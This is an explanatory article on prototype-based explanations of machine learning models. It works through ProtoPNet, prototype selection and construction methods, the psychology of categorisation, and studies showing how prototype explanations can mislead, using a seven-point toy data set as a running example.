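# Prototype-based explanations of machine learning models: how many prototypes, how they are made, and how dissimilar ones are used for contrast

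## What a prototype is and what it explains

A prototype-based explanation accounts for a machine learning model's output by pointing to a few representative cases, called prototypes, that the input resembles. For example, if a model estimates how long a patient will survive, the prototypes might be two earlier patients, one with short survival and one with moderate survival. The explanation would say that the estimate falls in between because the new patient resembles both. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) gives this example and recommends the approach partly because clinicians already think back to typical cases when they make judgements.

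Many other methods explain a prediction by scoring how much each feature of the input, such as a pixel or a lab value, mattered. A prototype-based explanation is instead a piece of data that a person can look at.

A model is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a row of lab values, and returns an output. Its developers fit it to a collection of past cases, called the training data. In classification, the output is a class, which is one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9.

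Measuring resemblance requires a distance, usually the Euclidean distance, which is the length of the straight line between two points. One can measure it between raw inputs, but two photographs of the same bird may differ in almost every pixel. A neural network converts an image, layer by layer, into other lists of numbers, and the list at a given layer is the image's embedding. Distances between embeddings often match what people care about much better, and they also depend on the model. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of explanations that use real training cases, repeat the warning that distances between raw inputs reveal more about the data than about how the model works.

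A prototype is a case, a part of a case, or a point in embedding space that stands for many others. Either a selection method picks it or training produces it. *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification* (Bien and Tibshirani, 2011) starts from the premise that the prototypes of a class should lie close to many training cases of that class and far from the cases of other classes. When tested on 7,291 scanned digits from US postal codes, the paper's method picked some 7s with a serif and some without, and avoided 7s that could pass for a 1. It also picked many more 0s than 1s, although the data contained roughly equal numbers of each, because people vary more in how they write a 0.

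### Seven points on a line

A data set small enough to check by hand shows how much the choice matters. Seven cases lie on a line, with class A at 0, 1, 2 and 9 and class B at 5, 6 and 7. So A has a tight group at the low end and one member on the far side of B.

The simplest way to turn prototypes into predictions is the nearest-prototype rule: give an input the class of the prototype closest to it. Bien and Tibshirani write it as

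$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\min_{l} \; \min_{z \in P_l} \; d(x, z)$$

where P_l is the set of prototypes for class l and d is the distance. The inner minimum finds the closest prototype within each class, and the outer one picks the class whose closest prototype is closest overall.

Each class first has one prototype in the middle of its group, at 1 for A and 6 for B. A new input at 8.4 lies 7.4 from the A prototype and 2.4 from the B prototype, so the rule assigns it to B, with the explanation "this case resembles 6, a typical B". If we add the case at 9 as a second prototype for A, the input lies only 0.6 from it, so the rule assigns the input to A, and the explanation becomes "this case resembles 9, a known A". Adding one prototype changes both the prediction and the explanation, even though the input and the data are the same.

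The first explanation was still true. With prototypes at 1 and 6, the rule switches from A to B at 3.5, halfway between them, and assigns everything above 3.5 to B, including the training case at 9, which is an A. A reader who sees "resembles 6" learns exactly why the rule answered B, but can't tell that the training case at 9 is only 0.6 away. Adding 9 as a prototype makes the rule switch back to A at 7.5, and it then gets all seven training cases right instead of six.

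It is less clear whether 9 is a prototype, because it represents only itself among the seven cases. It might be the first example of a genuine subgroup of A, or it might be a B with the wrong label, and seven cases are too few to tell. If the prototypes remain 1 and 6, the case at 9 is a criticism, the literature's term for a real example that the chosen prototypes represent badly.

### Three uses, and what "explains" means in each

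Poché and colleagues distinguish three jobs that people give to prototypes, and the word "explains" shifts its meaning from one to the next.

**Summarising a data set.** Prototypes can explain a data set by giving a person a fair picture of what it contains. This use doesn't require a model. A clustering method that returns actual cases as its cluster centres, such as k-medoids, already yields prototypes of this kind. Bien and Tibshirani's goal is that someone who sees only the prototypes should get a good sense of the whole training set. The pair 1 and 6 fails this test, because a reader who saw only those two would guess that A occurs only at the low end of the line.

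Prototypes can also explain a model post hoc, meaning after training and without changing its predictions. One can run the model on a set of prototypes and look for the ones it gets wrong, or select prototypes in the model's embedding space so that they reflect how the model groups its inputs. Poché and colleagues also describe M-PEER, which chooses prototypes for models that predict a number, using both the training data and the model's outputs.

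To explain a model here means roughly to let a person anticipate its answers, and an explanation can fail at this in a way a data summary can't. Suppose a model that nobody can inspect answers A below 3.5, B between 3.5 and 8, and A again above 8. A user who sees the prototypes 1 and 6, along with the model's answers on them, will reasonably expect B at 8.4, but the model answers A. The user predicts wrongly even though both prototypes show the model's answers correctly. So a post hoc explanation needs a check on its fidelity, meaning how often the account built from prototypes agrees with the model on other inputs.

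A prototype-based model that is interpretable by design computes its output by comparing the input with its prototypes, so showing that calculation explains the output. The nearest-prototype rule is the simplest example. In the neural versions that *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) surveys, the network extracts features from an image, compares them with its prototypes, and derives its decision from the similarity scores, so one can trace how much each prototype contributed.

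The case for this third use rests largely on the weakness of the post hoc one. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) argues that an explanation unconnected to the model's inner workings can be unreliable, so developers should build in the connection from the start. This is true, but the seven points show that a perfectly faithful explanation can accompany a wrong prediction. In a neural network, the calculation also shows only that the input is close to a prototype in the embedding, not which features make it close. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may assume that the colour made them similar when the model was responding to the shape.

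One set of prototypes can serve more than one of these purposes. Bien and Tibshirani mainly wanted to help specialists make sense of their data, but they also used the prototypes as a classifier, partly because accuracy gives a numerical measure of the set's quality. Still, success at one purpose is weak evidence of success at another, since a set can summarise the data well and reveal nothing about a model trained on them.

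### Neighbours, influential cases and counterfactuals

Other kinds of explanation also show someone a training case and are easily confused with prototypes. The seven points distinguish them from prototypes.

The nearest neighbours of an input are the training cases closest to it. For the input at 8.4 the nearest three are 9, 7 and 6; for an input at 1.2 they are 1, 2 and 0. Each input gets its own list of cases, which need not be typical of anything. Prototypes stay the same from one input to the next, and a method picks them for how they relate to the data as a whole. Using them takes less computation than a naive neighbour search, which has to compare the input with every training case. Because they stay the same, a person can also get to know them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats prototype methods as an alternative to nearest-neighbour methods. In a prototype method, the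 model learns a set of typical cases from the training data and compares each input with those.

An influential training case is one whose absence would have changed the model. If the rule keeps all seven cases as prototypes, it assigns 8.4 to A because of the case at 9. Without that case, the nearest one is at 7, so the prediction flips to B. Deleting any of the other six leaves the prediction at 8.4 unchanged. Retraining a large model once per deleted case takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions instead. The most influential cases may be quite unrepresentative. Poché and colleagues note that training cases the model fits badly get more influence, to the point that outliers can dominate. In their account, a prototype instead sits in a dense part of its class.

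A counterfactual is the case nearest the input to which the model gives a different answer. Some methods generate an artificial case, but Poché and colleagues use only real ones. With prototypes at 1, 6 and 9, the input at 8.4 goes to A. Its counterfactual is 7, the closest training case that goes to B, which shows how near the boundary is. The prototype of B is 6, because a prototype is meant to be typical of its class. Counterfactuals depend on the model's answers, not the true labels. With only 1 and 6 as prototypes, the input goes to B and its counterfactual is the case at 2, which is 6.4 away. The case at 9 is much closer and its true label is A, but the model now assigns it to B. Counterfactuals help answer the contrastive question of why one outcome (the fact) occurred rather than another (the foil).

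A single case can play several of these roles at once. The case at 9 is a neighbour of the input at 8.4, the most influential case for that input, and a prototype in one of the two prototype sets.

### One summary or every case

The word "prototype" was used in psychology before machine learning adopted it, and advocates of the method often cite that history to argue that people reason from typical examples, so explanations built on them should come naturally. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people agree strongly about which members of a category are its clearest cases, even when they dispute the category's boundaries. For instance, a robin is a clearer example of a bird than a penguin is. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch reports that better examples share more attributes with the rest of their category and fewer with rival categories, which is close to what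 Bien and Tibshirani later asked of a computed prototype. People are also faster to confirm that a typical member belongs to its category, and children learn typical members first.

Rosch called talk of *the* prototype of a natural category "a convenient grammatical fiction" for judgements of how typical members are, and she denied that her findings were a theory of how the mind stores or uses categories. So the appeal to human reasoning goes beyond her evidence. People rate robins as typical birds, but this doesn't show that they recognise a new bird by comparing it with a stored representation of a robin.

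Other psychologists did propose a stored summary. Posner and Keele suggested in 1968 that people who meet many members of a category form an impression of its central tendency and judge new items by that. This seemed to fit the evidence that people classify the central pattern of a category, which they have never seen, about as quickly and accurately as the patterns they trained on, and forget it less over several days. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, argued that no summary was necessary. In their model, people store individual cases, called exemplars, and the support for a category is the new item's summed similarity to the stored members of that category, divided by its summed similarity to all stored cases. Under this model, people classify a central pattern well because it is similar to many stored cases. In four experiments with geometric forms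 and schematic faces, the model fitted the data better than models that add up evidence from separate features, including prototype models. Robert Nosofsky then extended it to items that vary continuously, as *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* recounts.

On the line, the two views give different answers for the input at 8.4. Suppose similarity falls off exponentially with distance, so that a stored point at distance d has weight e^(−d). A learner who stores only the average of each class has 3 for A, where no A case lies, and 6 for B, and this gives A about 5 per cent of the support. A learner who stores all seven cases gives A about 60 per cent, nearly all of it from the case at 9.

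Laboratory studies in this tradition have mostly favoured exemplar models, but they used simple artificial stimuli. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, collected more than 500,000 human judgements on 10,000 photographs and tested both kinds of model on several numerical representations of the images, including neural network embeddings. Prototype models did about as well as exemplar models. Battleday and colleagues point out that the networks had learned embeddings in which simple boundaries separate the classes, which should help prototype models. However, the results were similar with raw pixels, which had not been transformed to separate the classes, and their simulations suggest that the large number of dimensions is part of the reason.

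The varying abstraction model falls between pure prototype and pure exemplar models. As *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes it, some exemplars merge while others stay separate, depending on the structure of the category. If 0, 1 and 2 merge into a prototype at 1, 9 stays separate, and 6 still represents B, the support for A at 8.4 rises to about 86 per cent. In *Abstraction and Generalization*, Zubek and Kuncheva compared four such intermediate models with the two pure ones on three artificial and three natural category structures. The varying abstraction model did well on categories that needed different amounts of merging, and so did an exemplar model with an adjustable sensitivity to distance.

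Machine learning methods span the same range. Bien and Tibshirani note that their rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification when every training case is a prototype, and *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) counts nearest-neighbour methods as prototype learning with no limit on the number of prototypes. But a person reading an explanation can use only a limited number. The rule needs at least three prototypes to classify all seven points correctly, and the idea of a prototype doesn't determine that number in advance.

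## How similarity to prototypes explains a prediction

The nearest-prototype rule predicts the class from a single prototype. Most neural versions instead add up evidence from many prototypes. The best known is ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built in *This Looks Like That* to recognise 200 bird species in photographs. It uses part-prototypes, each of which stands for a piece of a bird, such as a head or a wing. They wanted the network to justify its answer roughly as a birdwatcher would, by pointing to the head and naming the species that has a head like that.

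### From an image to a class

ProtoPNet takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Its convolutional network, the standard kind of neural network for images, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 locations. For each of these 49 locations, the network outputs a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. Each list is the embedding of one patch of the photograph.

Each prototype is a list of the same length, which makes it a point in the same space as the patches. Every species gets ten, for a total of 2,000. For each patch z and each prototype p, the network computes the Euclidean distance d between them and converts it into a similarity score:

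$$s(z, p) = \log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the patch matches the prototype exactly. With ε at 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a distance of 0.1 scores 4.6, and a distance of 1 scores 0.7. The score is therefore much higher for near-exact matches and differs little between patches that are far from the prototype.

For each prototype, the network then keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which measures the best match anywhere in the image. To get a total for each class, it multiplies these 2,000 best scores by that class's weights and adds up the results. The weights are around 1 for the class's own prototypes and mostly close to 0 for the rest, though some can be negative. The network predicts the class with the highest total, and the softmax function turns the totals into probabilities. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples,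 a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 on a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 on a prototype of its wing, and both scores count toward the species' total.

The line from the seven-point data set can serve as a toy embedding space, with one number per patch instead of 128. The prototypes stay at 1 and 9 for class A and at 6 for class B. An invented image has three patches, which the network places at 3.5, 6.1 and 8.4. Each class gives weight 1 to its own prototypes and 0 to the others.

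| Prototype | Class | Closest patch | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| 9 | A | 8.4 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| 6 | B | 6.1 | 0.1 | 4.61 |

A's total is 1.48 and B's is 4.61, so the network predicts B with a probability of about 96 per cent. In the earlier example, an input at 8.4 was classified as A because it was the only value. Here it is one of three patches, and it is outweighed by the patch at 6.1, which closely matches a prototype of B.

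The explanation consists of the input's matches with the top prototypes. For each match, a person sees the input patch, the training patch that the prototype stands for, and the score.

### How training shapes the prototypes

None of this would help if the prototypes were arbitrary points, so the training procedure has to place them somewhere meaningful. Chen and colleagues minimise a loss with three terms:

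$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1 \, \text{Clst} + \lambda_2 \, \text{Sep}$$

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p \in P_{y_i}} \min_{z \in x_i} \lVert z - p \rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p \notin P_{y_i}} \min_{z \in x_i} \lVert z - p \rVert^2$$

CrsEnt, the cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for wrong or unconfident classifications. In the other two terms, x_i is the set of patch embeddings of training image i, and P_{y_i} is the set of prototypes of its class. The cluster term is lower when every image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation term is lower when all of an image's patches are far from the prototypes of other classes. If the toy image is a B, its cluster term is 0.01, from the patch at 6.1, and its separation term is −0.36, from the patch at 8.4 and the A prototype at 9. Training would therefore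 tend to push that patch and the A prototype apart. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, retrained the model with its original settings, which give the cluster term ten times the weight of the separation term.

Training has three stages, and one can cycle through them more than once.

1. Gradient descent adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together, while the final weights stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.
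2. A projection step moves each prototype onto the closest patch embedding from the training images of its class.
3. A second optimisation adjusts only the final weights, with a penalty that drives the weights on other classes' prototypes towards 0.

The explanations depend on the projection step. After the first stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any picture. After projection, it is the embedding of an actual patch, so the network can display it. Projection can also change predictions. Suppose training on the seven points had left a prototype for A at 3, the average of the class. Projection would move it to 2, the closest A case. With B's prototype at 6, the boundary between the classes would shift from 4.5 to 4, so an input at 4.2 would change from A to B.

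Chen and colleagues prove that projection can't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move little and the winning class leads by a large enough margin. With ten prototypes per class, that margin is at least 13.9 points, however little the prototypes move, while an exact match with one prototype adds only 9.2 points at the ε used here. So the theorem applies only to the most confident predictions. In practice, ProtoPNet still scored at most 3.5 percentage points below the same network without prototypes on cropped bird photographs, and it scored slightly higher with two of the six underlying networks.

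### The argument that the model explains itself

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on models of this family. They give three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. For the displayed matches to tell a person why the model chose its class, three premises have to hold:

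1. The prediction depends only on the similarity scores.
2. A high score means that a part of the image resembles the prototype.
3. A person who looks at the two patches sees that same resemblance.

The projection step doesn't guarantee any of these. It gives each prototype a picture, but the picture may not convey what the score measured.

### Same display, different prediction

The prediction depends only on the similarity scores, because the final layer receives nothing else. But it depends on all 2,000 of them, and a typical display shows only the ten or so patches with the highest scores.

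*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows how an explanation that displays only the top-matching prototype can mislead. Its example is an invented model that tells royal penguins from emperor penguins. One image scores 8 for similarity to a royal penguin's beak and 3 or less for every other prototype, and the model predicts "royal penguin" by 115 points to 47. A second image also scores 8 for the royal beak, its top match, but it scores 7 and 6 for two parts of an emperor penguin, and the model predicts "emperor penguin" by 137 to 115. If the display contained only the top match, the explanation for both images would be "because of the royal beak", which would justify the wrong answer for the second.

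Their remedy is the abductive latent explanation. "Latent" refers to the embedding space, and "abductive" to a line of work that explains an output by finding conditions sufficient to produce it. Let v be the image to explain, f(v) its grid of embeddings, κ the model and c the class it predicted. A set of conditions E, which v meets, is an abductive latent explanation if

$$\forall x: \quad \phi_E(f(x), f(v)) \Rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

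Under this definition, every image x that meets the conditions gets the same prediction, so two images with different predictions cannot share an explanation.

The simplest way to build such an explanation is to lengthen the list of top matches until it guarantees the prediction. In the toy image, the top match is prototype 6 at 4.61. Each of the two A prototypes therefore scores at most 4.61, but together they could still reach 9.21 and beat B. For example, an image with patches at 1.2, 6.1 and 8.8 has the same top match, but A wins by 6.51 to 4.61. The next match in the toy image is prototype 9, an A prototype, at 1.33. The other A prototype, prototype 1, can't score higher than that, so A can't exceed 2.66, and these two matches guarantee B. For every rival class, the algorithm assumes the scores within the bounds that most favour the rival, and adds another prototype if the rival could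 win.

The alternative uses the triangle inequality. The patch at 6.1 lies 0.1 from prototype 6, which lies 3 from prototype 9, so the patch must lie between 2.9 and 3.1 from prototype 9. Its score there is about 0.1. One known distance bounds the patch's distance to every other prototype, but it does not limit the other patches, and an unconstrained patch could match an A prototype exactly. The toy image therefore needs three patch–prototype pairs, one per patch. After collecting enough pairs to guarantee the prediction, the algorithm removes any that the guarantee does not need.

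Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven image data sets and measured how long these explanations were. Four of the data sets show the range of lengths. The figures are averages for correct predictions, with averages for incorrect predictions in brackets. There were no incorrect predictions in the sample of handwritten digits.

| Data set | Top matches needed | Patch–prototype pairs needed |
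|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 36.9 (61.9) | 6.6 (19.4) |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 12.3 (140.6) | 992 (31,634) |
| CUB200 (bird species) | 217 (352) | 671 (98,000) |

The last number is the total number of prototype-patch pairs, 2,000 prototypes times 49 patches. When the bird model was wrong, the geometric method could guarantee the model's prediction only by listing every distance. Soria and colleagues therefore suggest that a long explanation could serve as a warning that the prediction is uncertain.

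They also conclude that nearly all explanations in ProtoPNet's original format are misleading, because the average is above ten on every data set except the digits. An average doesn't quite establish this. For correctly classified cars it is 12.3, so ten matches may still be enough for many images. The guarantee is also strict, because it has to hold for every combination of scores within the bounds, including some that may not correspond to any possible image. For birds, however, the average is more than twenty times the number usually shown, and these two points seem unlikely to explain all of that.

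Few people will study 217 bird patches to understand one prediction, which is a drawback of this remedy. Soria and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the length of the explanations as a finding about the networks, which need very many components before their explanations guarantee anything. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to newer networks that compare embeddings by the angle between them. The method still guarantees only that certain scores lead to a certain class, and a person also needs to know what the scores mean.

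### What a high score means

Some evidence suggests that a high score does mean resemblance on ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues looked up the image patches that score highest on a given prototype. For one prototype, the patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. They report that this pattern generally holds and that the exceptions are mostly background patches, which the procedure can remove automatically. But they give few examples, and they judged the resemblance themselves.

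Hoffmann and colleagues argue that, for the explanations to work, two patches should be similar for the model exactly when they look similar to a person. They trained three ProtoPNets on the same bird photographs and looked for patches that were similar for the model but not to a person, and the reverse.

Hoffmann and colleagues first took a photograph that the model classified correctly and in which it matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a head prototype to the bird's head. They then used an optimisation procedure to make the head prototype match some other part of the bird better, changing the pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which is too little for a person to see. In one example, the head prototype moved to the stomach. The species prediction stayed correct in the examples. They tried to move each of the five top prototypes in 200 photographs, and succeeded with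 at least one of the five in 99.5 per cent of photographs for one network and 93 per cent for another.

A stomach doesn't resemble a head in any ordinary sense, so a high similarity score in these images isn't a sign of resemblance. But the high scores appeared only after someone deliberately altered the images. One could reasonably reply that nobody doctors the photographs in a bird guide, and that almost any neural network fails under this kind of attack.

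In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species with JPEG, a common image format that leaves faint traces in the picture, and left the others as they were. Something similar could happen without an attacker if photographs of different species came from different sources. After training, the model's matches for compressed test photographs looked sensible. When the researchers fed in the uncompressed versions, which look almost identical to the human eye, the scores of the top prototypes dropped sharply, and other prototypes often took their place. Accuracy fell from 80–82 per cent to 45–50 per cent.

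In this case the scores arguably did measure a real resemblance, since compressed patches share compression traces and those traces predicted the species. The third premise failed, because someone who sees two heads side by side will attribute the match to shape or plumage. The JPEG result is probably the more worrying of the two for practical use. Hoffmann and colleagues point to medical imaging, where people are much worse at noticing an odd match than with birds.

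They also tried to fix both problems. Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately perturbed images, cut the success rate of the first attack to 34 and 27 per cent, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 percentage points. For the JPEG problem, they compressed random images from all species during training. This made the scores much steadier and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points compared with ordinary training, but it works only for a confounding trace that is already known.

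Even a network that resists such attacks may not categorise images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four image models built to withstand them, none of which used prototypes. The researchers generated images on which pairs of models gave opposite answers, then asked 60 people to categorise them. On the images made to target it, each model agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. People agreed with one another far more often. The images were chosen to provoke disagreement, so the result doesn't carry over to everyday photographs, but it counts against the hope that robustness alone would make models categorise images as people do.

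A prototype's picture can show the wrong kind of object. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) manipulated a newer prototype network so that its prototypes came from photographs of cars, and it still classified bird species with 85 per cent accuracy. Someone who saw whole cars would notice at once, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that the manipulation may be hard to spot when the display shows only small patches, because people tend to find the resemblance they expect.

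Mismatches also occur in models that no one has tampered with. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a case from a study with human raters in which ProtoTree, a related model that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to patches that may look quite unlike the prototypes to a person. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) measures the mismatch without human raters. It takes several models trained only on broad classes and tests whether an image's top prototype belongs to the same finer class. The finer classes matched for 19.5 per cent of images with the best earlier model and 39.9 per cent with the paper's own model, where chance would give 1 per cent. The similarity scores therefore carry a good deal of information that the models were not trained to provide, but even in the better model the top prototype usually came from a different finer class than the input.

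A fixed distance may not be able to match human judgements of similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that similarity can't be a distance, because people's judgements change with the context and with the direction of the comparison. The distance from a patch to a prototype is the same in both directions. Nosofsky found in 1986 that distances can fit human judgements very well if the dimensions are weighted differently in each context, but ProtoPNet's distance formula gives all dimensions equal weight for every image.

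### Saying which features are alike

If a person can't tell from two patches why they matched, the explanation could include the reason. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) was an early attempt to add such reasons to ProtoPNet's prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues describe a later network, LucidPPN, that makes the role of colour explicit but not that of shape or texture.

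Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, work out the idea for tables of data, where every feature has a name. They explain random forests, which are models that combine the answers of many decision trees. The prototypes are whole rows of the table, and two rows count as close if many of the trees sort them into the same final branch. Given an input and its nearest prototype, the method has three steps:

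1. Compute how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction for the input, and do the same for the prototype. Tree SHAP, a standard method for dividing up a prediction among the features, can supply the numbers.
2. Multiply the two importance scores for each feature, usually after rescaling them.
3. Highlight the features with the largest products, for instance all those above the average.

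The product of a feature's two importance scores is large only if the feature mattered in both cases. In an example about apple quality, ripeness has an importance of 3.65 for the apple in question and 3.16 for its prototype, so the method highlights it. Crunchiness has an importance of 1.38 for the apple but 0 for the prototype, so its product is 0 and the method drops it. Three of the seven features remain, so the person no longer has to compare two full rows of data and guess which features matter.

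The name "alike parts" is slightly misleading, because the products include the importance of the features but not their values. In a diabetes example, the method marks glucose as an alike part of a person with a reading of 102 and a prototype with a reading of 62. Glucose mattered to both predictions, but the readings aren't close. If the rescaling squares the importance scores, which is one option, it also removes the sign that shows whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. The method therefore identifies features to compare, but a person still has to check whether their values are alike.

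Karolczak and Stefanowski also use the importance scores to choose the prototypes, by adding a term to the selection objective so that different prototypes highlight different features. In the diabetes example, glucose was the only alike part under the original objective, while the new objective also gave age and family history.

To test whether this harms the prototypes, they measured the fidelity of the nearest-prototype rule to the forest on new cases, using six data sets and three selection algorithms. Fidelity rose in some tests, such as from 0.787 to 0.864 for one algorithm on the apples, and fell in others, such as from 0.942 to 0.856 for another algorithm on airline passengers' satisfaction. Overall it tended to rise slightly, but the trend was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p ≈ 0.068). The results do suggest that more varied prototypes needn't represent the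 forest any worse.

Fidelity doesn't measure whether the highlighted features help anyone understand a prediction, and Karolczak and Stefanowski leave that question to future user studies. They expect the method to work for neural networks with other measures of distance and importance. Photographs would need more than new measures, because a pixel doesn't have a fixed meaning as the ripeness column does. The same pixel may show a wing in one photograph and sky in another, so multiplying importance scores pixel by pixel wouldn't find what the two have in common.

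## What prototypes are made of

Most of the prototypes described so far are real cases, such as rows of a table, or pieces of them, such as patches of a photograph. But a prototype can also be an average, a point whose position is adjusted during training, or a whole region of embedding space. People can't see a point in embedding space, so the display has to show a stand-in, which may differ from what the model uses.

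The seven points show how much the construction matters. This table gives one prototype per class under four constructions.

| Construction | A's prototype | B's prototype | Rule switches from A to B at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medoid | 1 or 2 | 6 | 3.5 or 4 |
| Mean | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Median of neighbouring cases | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Learning vector quantization | 1 | 4.5 | 2.75 |

Under the nearest-prototype rule, all four get the same six cases right and the A at 9 wrong.

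### Real cases, averages and medians

A medoid is the real case with the smallest total distance to the other members of its class. In class A, cases 1 and 2 both have a total of 10. Squared distances would break the tie in favour of 2, because squaring gives more weight to the long distance to 9.

With a medoid, a person sees the exact case that the rule uses. Poché and colleagues add that real cases are plausible by definition, whereas methods that generate images can't ensure that their images look like real data. The drawback is that real cases include incidental details. A medoid photograph of a hen also shows a particular farmyard, and the viewer can't tell from the picture whether the farmyard matters.

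An average smooths out such accidents. The k-means algorithm assigns each case to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats until nothing changes. The mean is also the better summary by the usual measure, the sum of squared distances, which for A's four cases is 50 from the mean at 3 and 54 from the medoid at 2. But no A lies at 3. The case at 9 pulls the mean away from the middle of the main group, and the mean still doesn't represent that case. The number 3 at least looks like a possible case, while the pixel-by-pixel average of a hundred hen photographs is a blur.

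Part of this trouble comes from having too few prototypes. If class A gets two centres, k-means puts them at 1 and 9, and both are real cases.

Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler, who designed the original random forest software, proposed a construction between the two. Kuchar (2026), in *RFX-Fuse*, quotes their procedure, which works as follows:

1. Find the case that has the most members of the class among its k nearest neighbours. The distances come from the forest, as in Karolczak and Stefanowski's method.
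2. Among those neighbours, take the median of each feature separately. The medians form the prototype, and the 25th and 75th percentiles indicate how stable it is.
3. For a second prototype, repeat the procedure with the cases that were not among the first k.

If k is 3, ordinary distance replaces the forest's, and each case counts as its own neighbour, A's first prototype is 1, the median of 0, 1 and 2. Its quartiles are 0.5 and 1.5, and the case at 9 doesn't affect it. The only A left for the second prototype is 9, whose nearest neighbours are itself, 7 and 6. Their median is 7, so A's second prototype is a B. Avoiding this would mean taking the median over the A cases only, which the quoted wording doesn't require.

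Taking each feature's median separately can also produce a combination that no case has. Suppose three patients each have two of three symptoms, and each lacks a different one. Each symptom is present in two of the three patients, so the feature-wise median is a patient with all three symptoms. A medoid would at least be a real patient. Kuchar's own formula avoids the problem by stopping after the first step and returning the case it finds.

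### Vectors that training moves

The constructions so far describe where the cases lie. Learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen proposed in 1986, instead places prototypes by how well they classify. In the basic version, one takes the training cases one at a time and finds the closest prototype w to each case x. If the two have the same class, w moves towards x, and otherwise it moves away:

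$$w \leftarrow w \pm \eta \, (x - w)$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose class A's prototype starts at 3 and class B's at 6, with η at 0.1. The case at 0 is an A and is closest to A's prototype, so it pulls that prototype from 3 to 2.7. The case at 9 is also an A, but its closest prototype belongs to B, so it pushes that prototype away, from 6 to 5.7.

After many passes with very small steps, A's prototype settles at 1 and B's at 4.5, where the pulls from 5, 6 and 7 add up to 4.5 and cancel the push from 9. The single A at 9 therefore moves B's prototype below every case in B.

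*Complex-valued embeddings of generic proximity data* (2020) describes LVQ prototypes as typical examples of their classes and notes that people often praise the method as transparent for this reason. On the seven points, that description fits A's prototype but not B's. The method is still transparent because its prototypes lie in the same space as the data, as *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2020) points out. Even if an LVQ prototype isn't typical of its class, a doctor could read it as a list of lab values, which are the same numbers the classifier uses.

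Later versions update the prototypes differently. *A review of learning vector quantization classifiers* (2015) describes LVQ2.1, which moves the closest prototype of the right class and the closest of the wrong class at the same time, and only for cases near the boundary between them. The case at 9 is twice as far from A's starting prototype as from B's, so a narrow enough window around the boundary would exclude it, and it wouldn't move B's prototype. Generalized LVQ replaces the hand-made rules with gradient descent on an explicit cost function, which makes training converge faster, according to *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization for Classification in Randomized Neural Networks* (2021). Both versions still place prototypes where they help separate the classes, which doesn't guarantee that the prototypes are typical.

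### Showing a learned vector through a real patch

ProtoPNet's projection step replaces each learned vector with the vector of the nearest training patch. This lets the prototype be shown as an image, but it changes the model. The alternative is to leave the vector unchanged and show the nearest patch as an illustration.

This moves the error from the model to the explanation. In the earlier example, projection moved A's prototype from 3 to 2, which changed the answer for an input at 4.2 from A to B. If the model keeps 3 and only the display shows 2, the model still answers A, but a viewer going by the displayed prototype expects B.

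Peng, He and Chen (2025), in *ProtoSolo*, argue for keeping the prototype vector instead of replacing it with the nearest training feature. They trained ProtoPNet and their own network with and without replacement, and measured how far the unreplaced prototypes were from the nearest training feature. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, and a value of 1 is a perfect match.

| Network and data | Cosine similarity | Distance | Accuracy with replacement | Accuracy without |
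|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 0.93 | 1.36 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.95 | 1.16 | 86.1% | 89.9% |
| ProtoSolo, birds | 0.99 | 0.01 | 74.8% | 74.9% |
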